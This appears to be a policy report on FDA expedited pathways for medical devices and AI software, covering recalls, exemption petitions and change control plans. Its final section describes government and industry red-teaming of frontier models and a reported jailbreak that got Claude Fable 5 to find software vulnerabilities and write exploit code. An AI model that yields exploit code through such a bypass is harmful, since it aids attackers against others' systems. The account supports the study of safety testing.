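Nobody seems to have measured how much time breakthrough designation saves. Johnson found that breakthrough devices took an average of 3.2 years from designation to authorization, ranging from a few months to almost nine years. These figures cover only the 46 devices whose public documents gave a designation date, and there is no comparison group of similar devices without the designation.

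Seeking designation can even cause delay. Johnson cites reporting by STAT, a health news outlet, that some companies withdrew their applications to apply for the designation first. A 510(k) applicant that did this could wait up to 60 days for the designation and then, on average, get a review that was no faster. Companies probably wanted the designation for financial reasons, since it can attract investors and offered the prospect of quick Medicare coverage.

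### Breakthroughs that are equivalent to older devices

More than half of the breakthrough devices the FDA authorized in 2024 came through the 510(k) pathway. In the first half of 2026, 15 of 25 did, going by the submission numbers on the agency's list. In an article for Stanford Law School, Johnson calls the 2024 figure surprising, because each of these devices would seem to be both a breakthrough and substantially equivalent to an existing product.

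A device can be both a breakthrough and equivalent to an existing device because the FDA considers whether it could do better than the care patients get now when deciding on designation, but compares it with one particular predicate in the 510(k) review. The abscess version of BrainFlag would have no cleared alternative, so it could qualify as a breakthrough. But it would move urgent head scans up a queue, just as BrainFlag does, so the FDA could also find the two equivalent.

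The order in which products arrive also matters. If two companies have designations for the same new use and the first gets De Novo authorization, the second keeps its designation and can cite the first company's device as a predicate. In other cases, a company returns with a new version of its own device. The FDA's list includes Cerament G, an orthopedic product from Bonesupport, twice, for its De Novo authorization in 2022 and for a 510(k) in 2024.

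A device also doesn't need new technology to qualify. Johnson found a reason for the designation in the public documents of only 33 of 160 authorized breakthrough devices. The documents cited the best interest of patients for 18 of them, usually with another criterion, and breakthrough technology for 13. The share of newly authorized breakthrough devices with a published reason fell from half in 2018 to about 14 percent in 2024.

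A device can legally have breakthrough designation and be cleared through a 510(k), but the word "breakthrough" is misleading. Patients who hear it will probably assume someone has shown the device to be better than what they could already get.

### The trials behind breakthrough treatments

Kadakia and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, examined all 75 therapeutic breakthrough devices that the FDA authorized from January 2016 to September 2024. Craven (2025), in *Study*, reports that 34 had premarket approval and the rest came through the 510(k) or De Novo pathways. Sixty-seven had clinical testing before authorization, and eight had none.

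The tested devices had 75 pivotal studies in total, of which 39 were randomized and 61 had a comparison group. That is much stronger evidence than AI devices usually have. Much of the difference is due to device type, since nearly half of the breakthrough treatments needed premarket approval and hardly any AI devices do. Still, a breakthrough device may have better evidence than an ordinary one that went through a less demanding pathway.

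The trials had serious weaknesses, though. About half of the 81 primary endpoints were surrogates, and the median follow-up was six months. The trials missed 12 of the 66 endpoints that companies tested statistically. A missed endpoint is an awkward result for a device that is supposed to offer more effective treatment, but it doesn't prove that the device is useless. The trial may have been too small, or other results may have been convincing.

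The FDA required further studies after authorization for 30 of the 75 devices, and 19 of the 46 studies it ordered ran late. It required none for the other 45, so no one had to resolve any doubts their first trials left about whether the devices help patients.

Kadakia and colleagues conclude that the program has sped up access more than earlier FDA programs did, because 127 devices came through it from 2016, compared with 178 through expedited review from 1991 to 2015, or roughly 14 a year instead of seven. The increase shows that more devices now get expedited treatment, but it doesn't show that each one arrives sooner. They suggest that the FDA be more selective and require a plan for clinical testing before it grants the designation. Both suggestions seem reasonable, although Congress might have to act first, because the statute requires the FDA to designate any device that meets the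 criteria.

### Recalls of breakthrough devices

Johnson matched the 160 breakthrough devices authorized by June 2025 with the FDA's recall database and found that 17 had at least one recall. One had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, and the other 16 had Class II recalls.

The Class I recall was for the catheter that doctors use to insert Harmony, Medtronic's replacement heart valve. The FDA approved Harmony in March 2021, and Medtronic recalled the catheter about a year later because part of it could break during the procedure. The problem affected six patients and injured at least one, though not fatally. Valves of this kind can spare patients open-heart surgery, so a longer review might have prevented the injury but forced other patients to wait or have the riskier operation.

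Kadakia and colleagues found nine recalled devices among the 75 therapeutic breakthrough devices alone. Gupte and colleagues counted only eight among all 128 breakthrough devices on the market by September 2024, so they evidently missed some, and their suggestion that the low number reflects a strong safety profile is too generous.

Priority review has a longer record than the current program. Johnson, Ong, Ly and Redberg (2020) compared high-risk devices approved after priority review with those approved after standard review, and found that the priority devices were recalled more often and sooner. Hurried reviewers could have missed more defects, but priority devices also tend to be more novel, which could explain the extra recalls. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that haste did harm.

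Johnson cites a study by Everhart and colleagues that found makers of breakthrough devices generally reported adverse events sooner than other makers, but were twice as likely to report deaths late. If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale because it expects to learn more afterwards, late reports of deaths weaken the case for doing so.

Johnson's main objection is that patients injured by a breakthrough device could bear the risk of its early approval and have little chance of compensation. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, premarket approval protects companies from many injury claims under state law, whereas 510(k) clearance does not. Johnson expects courts to give breakthrough devices with premarket approval the same protection, even when the FDA relaxed its expectations for the trials. Johnson would weaken this protection for breakthrough devices, or at least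 have the FDA supervise them more closely.

Rogers's results support the idea, since safety seemed to improve most at large companies, which had the most to lose from lawsuits. But legal risk could discourage companies from developing treatments for patients who have no others. The dispute matters less for AI devices, because most have 510(k) clearance and their makers can already be sued.

### Comparison with other high-risk devices

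Seventeen recalls among 160 devices, or about 11 percent, could look high or low depending on the comparison.

| Group | Devices | Devices with a recall | Time on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized breakthrough devices | 160 | 17 (11%) | Up to 9 years, but 18 months or less for 65 devices |
| Breakthrough treatments | 75 | 9 (12%) | 2.4 years on average |
| High-risk treatments with premarket approval | 193 | 68 (35%) | About 1.5 to 11.5 years |
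| AI devices | 950 | 60 (6%) | Mostly a few years |

The third row comes from *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026), which followed devices approved from 2014 through 2023 until July 2025 and counted only serious recalls. The apparent differences between the rows do not justify concluding that breakthrough devices are three times as safe as this group, or that AI devices are safer still.

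The groups differ in how risky their devices are. Suppose that 30 percent of devices with premarket approval and 10 percent of all others are eventually recalled, whether or not they have Breakthrough designation. The recall rate would be about 17 percent in a group where a third of devices had premarket approval, and about 10 percent on the AI list, where hardly any do. The designation would then appear to raise the risk of recall by two-thirds even though it had no effect.

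Recall rates differ by device type even within the highest risk class. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that 47 percent of the life-supporting or life-sustaining devices in Mooghali and colleagues' study had a serious recall, compared with 30 percent of the others. For Class I recalls, the figures were 23 and 4.5 percent. Heart devices also had more Class I recalls than other devices.

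Follow-up time may matter most. The median recall in the study came 2.6 years after approval, but 65 of Johnson's 160 breakthrough devices had been on the market for 18 months or less. If those 65 devices are going to have recalls, many of those recalls have not happened yet.

Mooghali and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between devices with and without the designation in their group of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices, all of which had premarket approval. They found no significant association between the designation and serious recalls. But the FDA's list suggests that only about 20 to 25 of the devices had the designation. With so few, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference in recall rates only if it was about 30 percentage points or more. The result is evidence against a very large effect, but it is compatible with a moderate one.

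The design of the pivotal study did predict Class I recalls. One in three devices tested without a control group had such a recall, compared with 12 percent of those tested against non-concurrent controls, such as earlier patients, and 6 percent of those tested against a concurrent control group. This is evidence for rigor, but companies may be more likely to skip a control group when patients are very sick and have no alternative, and devices for such patients are riskier anyway.

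Seventy-two percent of the recalls had causes that predated approval, such as a flawed design. Better testing would not necessarily have caught them. The pivotal studies typically followed patients for only six to nine months, so even studies twice as long would have missed many faults that took years to appear. Serious recalls were more common among devices for which the FDA required a study after approval, at 40 percent compared with 23 percent, probably because the FDA orders such studies for the devices it is most concerned about.

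### AI devices with the designation

STAT's *Beyond detection* (2026) analyzed publicly known designations, including those of devices not yet on the market. It found that the FDA now seems to favor AI that can do what doctors can't, such as detect several cancers from a single image or predict a patient's risk of dying from heart failure. Software that only makes a doctor somewhat better at an existing task seems less likely to qualify than before.

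Some ambitious products with breakthrough designation have already reached the market. In the first four months of 2026, the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to Bayesian Health's software for flagging sepsis, Aidoc's software for flagging several conditions on body scans, and two Anumana algorithms for detecting signs of particular heart and lung diseases in an electrocardiogram. Artera's prostate cancer software also had the designation.

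Software that looks for many conditions at once could help more patients, but it needs much more testing. If BrainFlag's 150 confirmed cases were spread evenly over ten conditions, there would be only 15 of each. Even if the software caught all 15 cases of one condition, its true miss rate for that condition could be as high as 18 percent.

No published study appears to give a recall rate for AI devices with Breakthrough designation. Johnson did not separate AI from other products, and Kadakia and colleagues looked only at treatments, whereas most AI devices help with diagnosis. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues reported the designation as a factor in their studies of AI recalls.

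A researcher could match the FDA's list of AI devices with its list of breakthrough authorizations, but would not yet learn much. Judging by product names and makers, perhaps 30 to 40 authorized breakthrough devices use AI. At the 6 percent rate that Lee and colleagues found, about two of them would have a recall. Even with more devices, researchers couldn't tell whether faster review or lighter evidence was responsible for the recalls unless the FDA published what it had changed for each device. Johnson found only three approval summaries that mentioned whether the designation had altered the clinical study or other requirements, and only one gave much detail.

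## Exemptions, pre-approved changes and evidence after launch

Even a device with Breakthrough designation needs authorization before sale. The FDA could save makers more time by exempting some AI products from review, approving later changes in advance, or letting patients use a device while its maker is still collecting evidence. In 2026 the FDA refused to exempt a large group of radiology products, but it already approves some changes in advance and has begun a pilot that lets patients use certain devices before authorization.

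### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai is an Australian company whose software reads chest X-rays and head scans. In October 2025, it asked the FDA to let experienced makers of radiology AI launch further products without a 510(k). The petition covered software that triages scans, detects abnormalities or helps diagnose them.

Under the terms the FDA (2025) published for comment, one clearance for a triage product would exempt a company's later triage products. One clearance for detection or diagnosis would exempt its later products for either task. BrainFlag's maker could therefore have used the exemption to launch software that flags blood clots in the lungs, but not software that marks tumors on mammograms.

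Makers would still have had to meet the special controls for each type of device, which include performance tests. They would also have had to monitor their products after launch and sell them only to sites that trained their staff. Formally, the exemption would have kept the requirement for evidence and removed only the FDA's check on it. But according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, Harrison.ai also wanted makers to have more freedom in choosing their test methods, so the evidence would probably have changed too.

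The FDA can exempt a Class II device type if it decides that a 510(k) isn't necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. If it doesn't answer a petition for exemption within 180 days, the petition counts as granted. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* dates one such petition to October 22 and its refusal to April 1, 2026, about three weeks before the deadline.

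### The case for the exemption

Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients were missing out. Its chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorized for only five in the US, according to *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), a RealClearHealth opinion piece by Dreyer and Hillis, two doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital with ties to the company. They also cite a review that found that 97 percent of ophthalmology AI devices were available in the European Union and 8 percent in the US.

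These figures show a large difference in access, but they don't measure how much patients lose by it. Some companies may never have applied to the FDA, and some of the missing products may not be very good. European doctors also had far more stents to choose from than American doctors, yet Grennan and Town found that the American trials were worth the wait.

The argument is stronger for hospitals that are short of radiologists. Harrison.ai points out in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the refusal, that chest X-rays taken at night in rural areas may go unread until much later. Software that checked each one for a hundred conditions could find some diseases sooner.

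Testing such a product is also expensive. If the FDA wanted 150 confirmed cases of each of 124 findings, Harrison.ai would need up to 18,600 labeled cases, and some of the findings are rare. Quibim, another radiology AI company, told the FDA that makers end up seeking clearance for one finding at a time, although a radiologist looks for everything at once. The complaint is mainly about how little each product covers, since the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025.

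Lunit, which also sells radiology AI, argued that repeated 510(k)s from experienced makers bring "diminishing returns for safety". It added that the exemption would keep unproven manufacturers from entering the market indiscriminately. That may protect patients, but it would also protect established companies from competition.

### Objections from radiologists and patients

Most of the comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) objected that success with one product is weak evidence that the next will work. Mammograms and lung scans differ in their physics, artifacts and patient populations, and even a model that works in one hospital can do much worse in another. RSNA also warned that AI failures can go unnoticed, because a model that misses a finding can still appear to be working normally.

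The American College of Radiology (2026) was more open to a compromise. Its members worried that hospitals would end up checking devices without dedicated payment for the work. A large teaching hospital could test a new product on its own scans, but a small practice would mostly have to trust the maker.

The college also pointed out that exempt devices would have no 510(k) summary, the main public source of information about how a device performs. Audits like Lin's and Windecker's therefore could not cover them. If the FDA granted the petition, the college wanted the agency to require a public summary for each device and participation in an independent national registry.

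Companies disagreed with one another too. RevealDx, which had just received its own clearance, asked the FDA to reject the whole petition because nobody had established that monitoring after launch works for these products.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA generally considers four factors when deciding whether to exempt a Class II device. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026) and Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describe how it applied them.

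| Condition for an exemption | The FDA's view of these radiology devices |
|---|---|
| No significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks | They still present meaningful risks |
| Makers and doctors know what makes the device safe and effective | Not yet for all uses |
| Users can readily detect a harmful change before it hurts anyone, or the change adds no material risk | Users often can't tell, and changes could affect safety |
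| Changes are unlikely to move the device to another class | Some changes could |

The third condition is the hardest for diagnostic software to meet. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists can see when the software goes wrong because they look at the same images. The FDA replied that the right answer for an individual patient may not be known until after a misdiagnosis. If software marks a spot on a mammogram, for example, a radiologist may not be able to tell whether it is cancer without a biopsy.

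Harrison.ai had also pointed to the small number of adverse events involving these devices. The FDA answered that makers and hospitals don't document errors such as false positives as adverse events, and that its own reviews may have kept the numbers low (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). For example, if 10 percent of new products had a serious defect and reviewers stopped four-fifths of those, only about 2 percent of the products on sale would be defective. Ending review because that share looked low would raise it to 10 percent.

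The FDA also objected that makers would decide for themselves what monitoring was enough, and that the agency would have no way to evaluate their plans. It called this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health".

The refusal carries some weight because the agency had reasons to say yes. The Trump administration had told it to remove barriers for health AI companies, and the new head of its digital health center had worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

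### Every 510(k) on hold

The FDA's most striking evidence came from its own files. It examined all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code, the label for a narrow type of device. Carey reports that the agency had put every one of them on hold, in each case for reasons that included problems with the maker's performance tests or their results. In many cases, the maker already had authorization for a similar product. (Harrison.ai's own account gives performance testing as the reason in "most cases".)

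This badly weakens Harrison.ai's petition, which depended on the idea that a company with one clearance knows how to test its next product. Under the exemption, companies with an earlier clearance could have started selling products whose tests FDA reviewers found inadequate.

It is less clear how much harm the reviewers prevented. A hold is a request for more information, and the FDA eventually cleared all these products. One maker may only have had to explain its statistics, while another may have had to run a new study, drop a claim or fix its software. If five in a hundred products had a fault that would have hurt patients, the holds were valuable, but they delayed the other 95 for little benefit. The figure also leaves out any products that the FDA rejected or makers withdrew, which are the most likely to have had serious faults.

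Harrison.ai takes the same figure as a sign that the FDA's expectations need a closer look. This is reasonable, because when even experienced companies always fall short at the first attempt, unclear instructions could be part of the cause. The FDA could test this by publishing the most common reasons for holds and checking whether later submissions improve. Better first submissions would save time without reducing the evidence.

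Harrison.ai also complains that the FDA doesn't track how often makers remove findings from a product in response to reviewers. A product with fewer findings may be safer because the maker dropped claims it couldn't support, or it may lack a useful finding that was too expensive to test. Counting these changes would take little work and would help both sides of the argument.

### Tests of the software alone

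Since the refusal, Harrison.ai has backed a proposal that the FDA accept tests of the software alone. These would replace reader studies, such as the one in which 14 radiologists read mammograms with and without Transpara. The American College of Radiology suggested something similar for exempt devices, as long as only doctors qualified to read the images without help could use the devices. Testing the software alone is cheaper, so a company could afford to cover many more findings.

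The history of older mammography software is a reason for caution. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these programs, which could mark suspicious spots, spread widely before there was good evidence that they helped patients. A large study of routine practice later found that radiologists detected no more cancers with the software than without it, and some missed more.

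The first of these programs reached the market in 1998 through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding pathway, and that did not prevent the problem. Even so, a reader study is more likely than a standalone test to reveal it. For a product with 124 findings, a sensible compromise might be reader studies for the common and dangerous ones and standalone tests for the rest.

### The 2021 proposal

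The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, tried to exempt some AI devices before Harrison.ai's petition. In the last week of the first Trump administration, it proposed exempting 84 types of device from the 510(k). AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that the list included AI and computer-aided detection software, such as programs that look for disease on CT scans of the lungs.

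The new administration withdrew the proposal three months later. The FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) explains that the department had relied entirely on counts of adverse event reports. For 50 of the device types, it had considered only reports of deaths. One type of catheter had no death reports but 52 reports of injuries and 13 of malfunctions. The list also included a home ventilator. The FDA found no evidence that the department had consulted the agency.

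The agency's criticism applies to any exemption based on a low number of reports, because the number of reports is almost no evidence of whether a device works. The 2021 proposal was much cruder than Harrison.ai's, which at least required an earlier clearance and monitoring after launch.

Exemptions can still make sense for other devices. Rogers found no clear loss of safety when the FDA removed review for device types with few reported injuries. But most of those types had been in use for decades, while radiology AI is much newer and changes quickly.

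### Changes approved in advance

The FDA suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans instead of an exemption. A maker submits such a plan with its device, and the FDA reviews the two together. If the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new submission.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe each change, set out how the maker will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. The plan is optional and covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

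Suppose BrainFlag's maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners. In its plan, the company says it may retrain the algorithm on images from additional scanner models. It promises to test each new version on 150 confirmed bleeds and 150 normal scans from the new scanner, none of them used in training. It also promises to release a version only if that version flags at least 138 of the bleeds and raises no more false alarms than the original.

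A year later, the company retrains BrainFlag for a new scanner, and the software flags 141 of the 150 bleeds with no increase in false alarms. The company can release the update and keep a record of the test. If the new version flagged only 132, the change would fall outside the plan even though the plan mentioned new scanners. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for companies, agency staff explained that a change must be on the list and that the maker must follow the agreed methods and performance targets.

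Adding software that detects skull fractures would also be outside the plan, because the maker never listed it and the FDA never saw a test for it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies* makes the general point that a plan does not give blanket permission for new intended uses, software that keeps learning on its own, or unrestricted replacement of the model.

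A poorly written plan could let bad updates through. If a new version really catches only 90 percent of bleeds, it has about a one in four chance of passing by flagging at least 138 out of 150. If the company trained five such versions and tested each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass would be about three in four. Reviewers should therefore limit the number of attempts or ask for a larger test after each failure.

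The targets should also stay fixed, to prevent the slow decline in performance that can happen along a chain of predicates. Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already been updated under a plan of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and its maker also compared the two versions' results in subgroups of patients.

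These plans can save time and also make devices safer. RSNA points out that an algorithm may get worse as scanners and patients change if its maker can't easily update it. When BrainFlag misread images from one scanner, a retrained version could have needed its own 510(k), and hospitals might have waited months for it. With a suitable plan, the company could have sent out the fix as soon as it passed the test.

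RSNA wants the plans to be mandatory and wants hospitals to be able to report problems directly to the FDA, because the maker otherwise judges its own updates. Harrison.ai objects that the plans don't lower the cost of getting a product with many findings cleared. That is true, but the cost of evidence is a separate issue from whether every update needs a full review. For updates, agreeing on the test in advance is probably the safest way to save time, although no studies seem to compare the recall rates of devices with and without these plans.

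### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA's Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes pilot, or TEMPO, goes further by letting patients use some digital health devices before the agency has authorized them. The FDA chooses not to enforce some requirements, and in return makers collect data on how patients do and share it with the agency.

The TEMPO pilot is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions when patients' health improves. Arnold & Porter reports that 150 companies had signed up for ACCESS by April 2026. The FDA planned to accept up to about ten makers into TEMPO in each of four clinical areas, but it had reportedly accepted only four participants by September.

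Paying for results gives companies a reason to collect the data, which many earlier schemes didn't do. But an improvement in patients' health doesn't show that a device caused it. People often join a blood pressure program when their readings are unusually high, and many would have lower readings a few months later anyway. To tell whether the device helped, the FDA would need a comparison group, such as similar patients who start using the device later.

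The risk is probably modest while the pilot is small and covers devices whose mistakes doctors can correct. A bigger concern is that patients and companies will depend on the devices by the time the pilot ends, which could make it hard for the FDA to enforce the requirements again. The 2021 proposal similarly began as an attempt to make temporary pandemic relief permanent.

### Finding faults after launch

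Any plan to collect evidence after launch depends on someone noticing when a device gets worse. STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a 2024 GAO report in which the FDA described its methods of monitoring devices on the market as "inadequate". *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after launch, says that a gradual decline in an algorithm's performance doesn't count as a reportable event, so the FDA's database can't capture it.

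Suppose BrainFlag's sensitivity falls from 92 to 86 percent as hospitals replace their scanners. A single hospital with 50 bleeds a year couldn't tell the extra misses from bad luck. Across fifty such hospitals, though, BrainFlag would miss about 350 bleeds a year instead of 200, a difference too large to be chance. A registry that combined their results would reveal the problem in months.

This is why the American College of Radiology's proposal for a national registry is worth taking seriously even without an exemption. BrainFlag would be fairly easy to monitor because a radiologist reads every scan, so the registry could compare the software's flags with the final reports. The registry would miss bleeds that both the software and the radiologist overlooked.

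Devices built on generative AI, the subject of the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, would be harder to monitor. A program that drafts a whole radiology report can report a finding that isn't there, leave one out or place a real finding on the wrong side of the body. No single figure like BrainFlag's sensitivity covers all these errors, and testing before launch can't include every question a doctor might ask.

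Another difficulty is that a company building a medical product on another company's language model may not control when that model changes. For a change control plan to work, the device maker would probably have to keep using a fixed version and repeat its tests before switching to a new one. A discussion paper doesn't settle any of this, and makers still need authorization in the meantime.

### Late studies of devices and cancer drugs

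Regulators have often accepted evidence from studies done after launch, but those studies have often been late, as many were for breakthrough treatments. In *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices Between 2013 and 2022*, See and colleagues (2024) examined 157 heart and blood vessel devices with the most serious class of recall. Only 42 had gone through clinical testing before sale, and the studies that the FDA required afterwards were often delayed, which made them a poor substitute for earlier testing.

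Cancer drugs provide a longer record. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size. The company then has to run a trial to confirm that the drug helps patients. If the trial fails or never happens, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed these drugs in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, a cohort study in *JAMA*. They counted each use of a drug separately, and 46 uses had more than five years of follow-up.

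| Outcome after more than five years | Uses of cancer drugs |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Still unresolved | 7 (15%) |

Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46, so the FDA granted at least nine of the 29 conversions without evidence of either. It often accepted evidence of delayed cancer growth instead. That is another surrogate, although the delay can matter to patients if it postpones symptoms.

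Accelerated approval also had benefits. Patients got access to the 20 treatments that did help years earlier than they would have if the FDA had waited for the second trial. The agency also became quicker to act on bad results, and the typical time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period. But 3.6 years is still a long time for a toxic drug that doesn't work to stay in use, and the seven unresolved uses had been on the market for a median of 6.3 years.

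Later evidence is in some ways easier to get for cancer drugs. Companies earn a lot from them, so they can afford the trials, and doctors record deaths carefully. A small company that sells triage software has less money, and the software's benefit is harder to see. But software produces data every time someone uses it, and its maker can usually run a study much faster than a drug company can.

### Clearances that expire

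Under accelerated approval, a drug stays on sale until the FDA acts, so the company benefits from delay. If clearances lapsed automatically without confirming data, as Lee and colleagues suggest, a company that delayed would lose its market, so it would have a strong reason to finish the confirmatory study on time.

For BrainFlag, a deadline of two or three years for the study would be realistic. A comparison of times to treatment would need about 250 patients with bleeds in each group, and ten hospitals that each see 50 bleeds a year would have enough for both groups in one year. The company could choose at random which hospitals get the software first and use the others as the comparison group. It would need somewhat more patients in practice, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar waiting times, but the deadline would leave time to include them.

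The company should start the study before or soon after launch. Once every hospital has the software, few will agree to switch it off for a comparison. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that confirmatory trials of accelerated-approval drugs be underway before approval, and the same rule would make sense here.

The FDA would also need people to read the results. If clearances expired after three years, the agency could receive hundreds of renewal files a year at the 2025 rate of authorizations. It could reduce the work by letting similar products share one study and by exempting software that can be evaluated using stored scans alone.

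An automatic deadline works only if companies believe that the regulator will enforce it. In the European Union, certificates for medical devices already last at most five years. In 2023, the EU extended the deadlines for many older certificates that were about to expire because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices. The European Commission has since proposed relaxing the expiry rules. Arnold & Porter reports that Team-NB, which represents the organizations that issue the certificates, sees the proposal as a loss of scrutiny, although those organizations also earn fees from renewals.

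The threat is more believable for software like BrainFlag, because hospitals could go back to reading scans in the order they arrive. It is much less believable for an implant already in patients' bodies, or for the only treatment for a fatal disease. For those products, requiring more of the evidence before sale would be safer.

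## Pressure to shorten the review of frontier AI models

Unlike medical devices, frontier models need no US approval before release, so pre-release review depends mostly on what developers agree to. Even so, in 2026 the US government greatly expanded its testing from almost nothing, and in June its export controls led one developer to withdraw two models. But around the same time, the White House cut the longest review it was considering from 90 days to 30.

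### Who tests a frontier model

The developer tests the model first, measuring what it can do, trying to get around its safeguards (red-teaming) and fixing the weaknesses it finds. Outside testers often join in the last weeks before release. In the US, the main government tester has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

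Anthropic followed this pattern with Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organizations and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

CAISI had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI before it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so it can see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the expansion a sharp change for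 an administration that had put rapid innovation first to beat China.

### From 90 days to 30

The change came after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company gave it only to selected partners. The White House then drafted an executive order under which developers would voluntarily submit their models for up to 90 days of government review.

President Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes the withdrawal to concerns that the order could hinder US competitiveness (*Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with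 AI Developers*). Trump signed a revised version twelve days later. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it cut the review period to 30 days.

The text of the order, Executive Order 14409, is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to set up a voluntary process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
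2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, although news reports often describe them as coming just before public release. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would wait 44 days. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part.

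The cut from 90 days is also hard to interpret because no one had carried out the draft's 90-day government review. Outside testers were already getting a few weeks, so 30 days may not be a reduction in practice.

The case for the shorter window depends on how much reviewers would find in the last 60 days. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and those 60 days would raise the chance of finding it by 10 percentage points. The extra time would then prevent, on average, 1 percent of the harm the flaw could do. The delay is not worthwhile if the flaw is a gap in the safeguards that the developer could close in a day, but it could be very worthwhile if the flaw would let a criminal shut down a power grid before anyone noticed.

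The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the process could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. Unlike the 1992 act that sped up drug reviews, it sets a deadline without paying for more reviewers.

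Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability. A model that was unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen, but only average at hacking, would not be covered.

Some critics thought the order was far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it was voluntary, according to California Insider. The White House called it a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

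### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the government had told Anthropic the release would be the order's first test case.

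On June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. According to Fox Business, administration officials worried that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and of not taking the request for a fix seriously. A source close to the company replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

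*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents Anthropic's evidence. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

A jailbreak is dangerous mainly if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic described specific tests of this that others could repeat, while the public heard the administration's case mostly from unnamed officials. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling this jailbreak minor, but the public evidence favors that view. The government's first reaction is easier to defend, because three days after launch no one could be sure how far the technique would reach.

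The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after users had been without it for 19 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier blocked it in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

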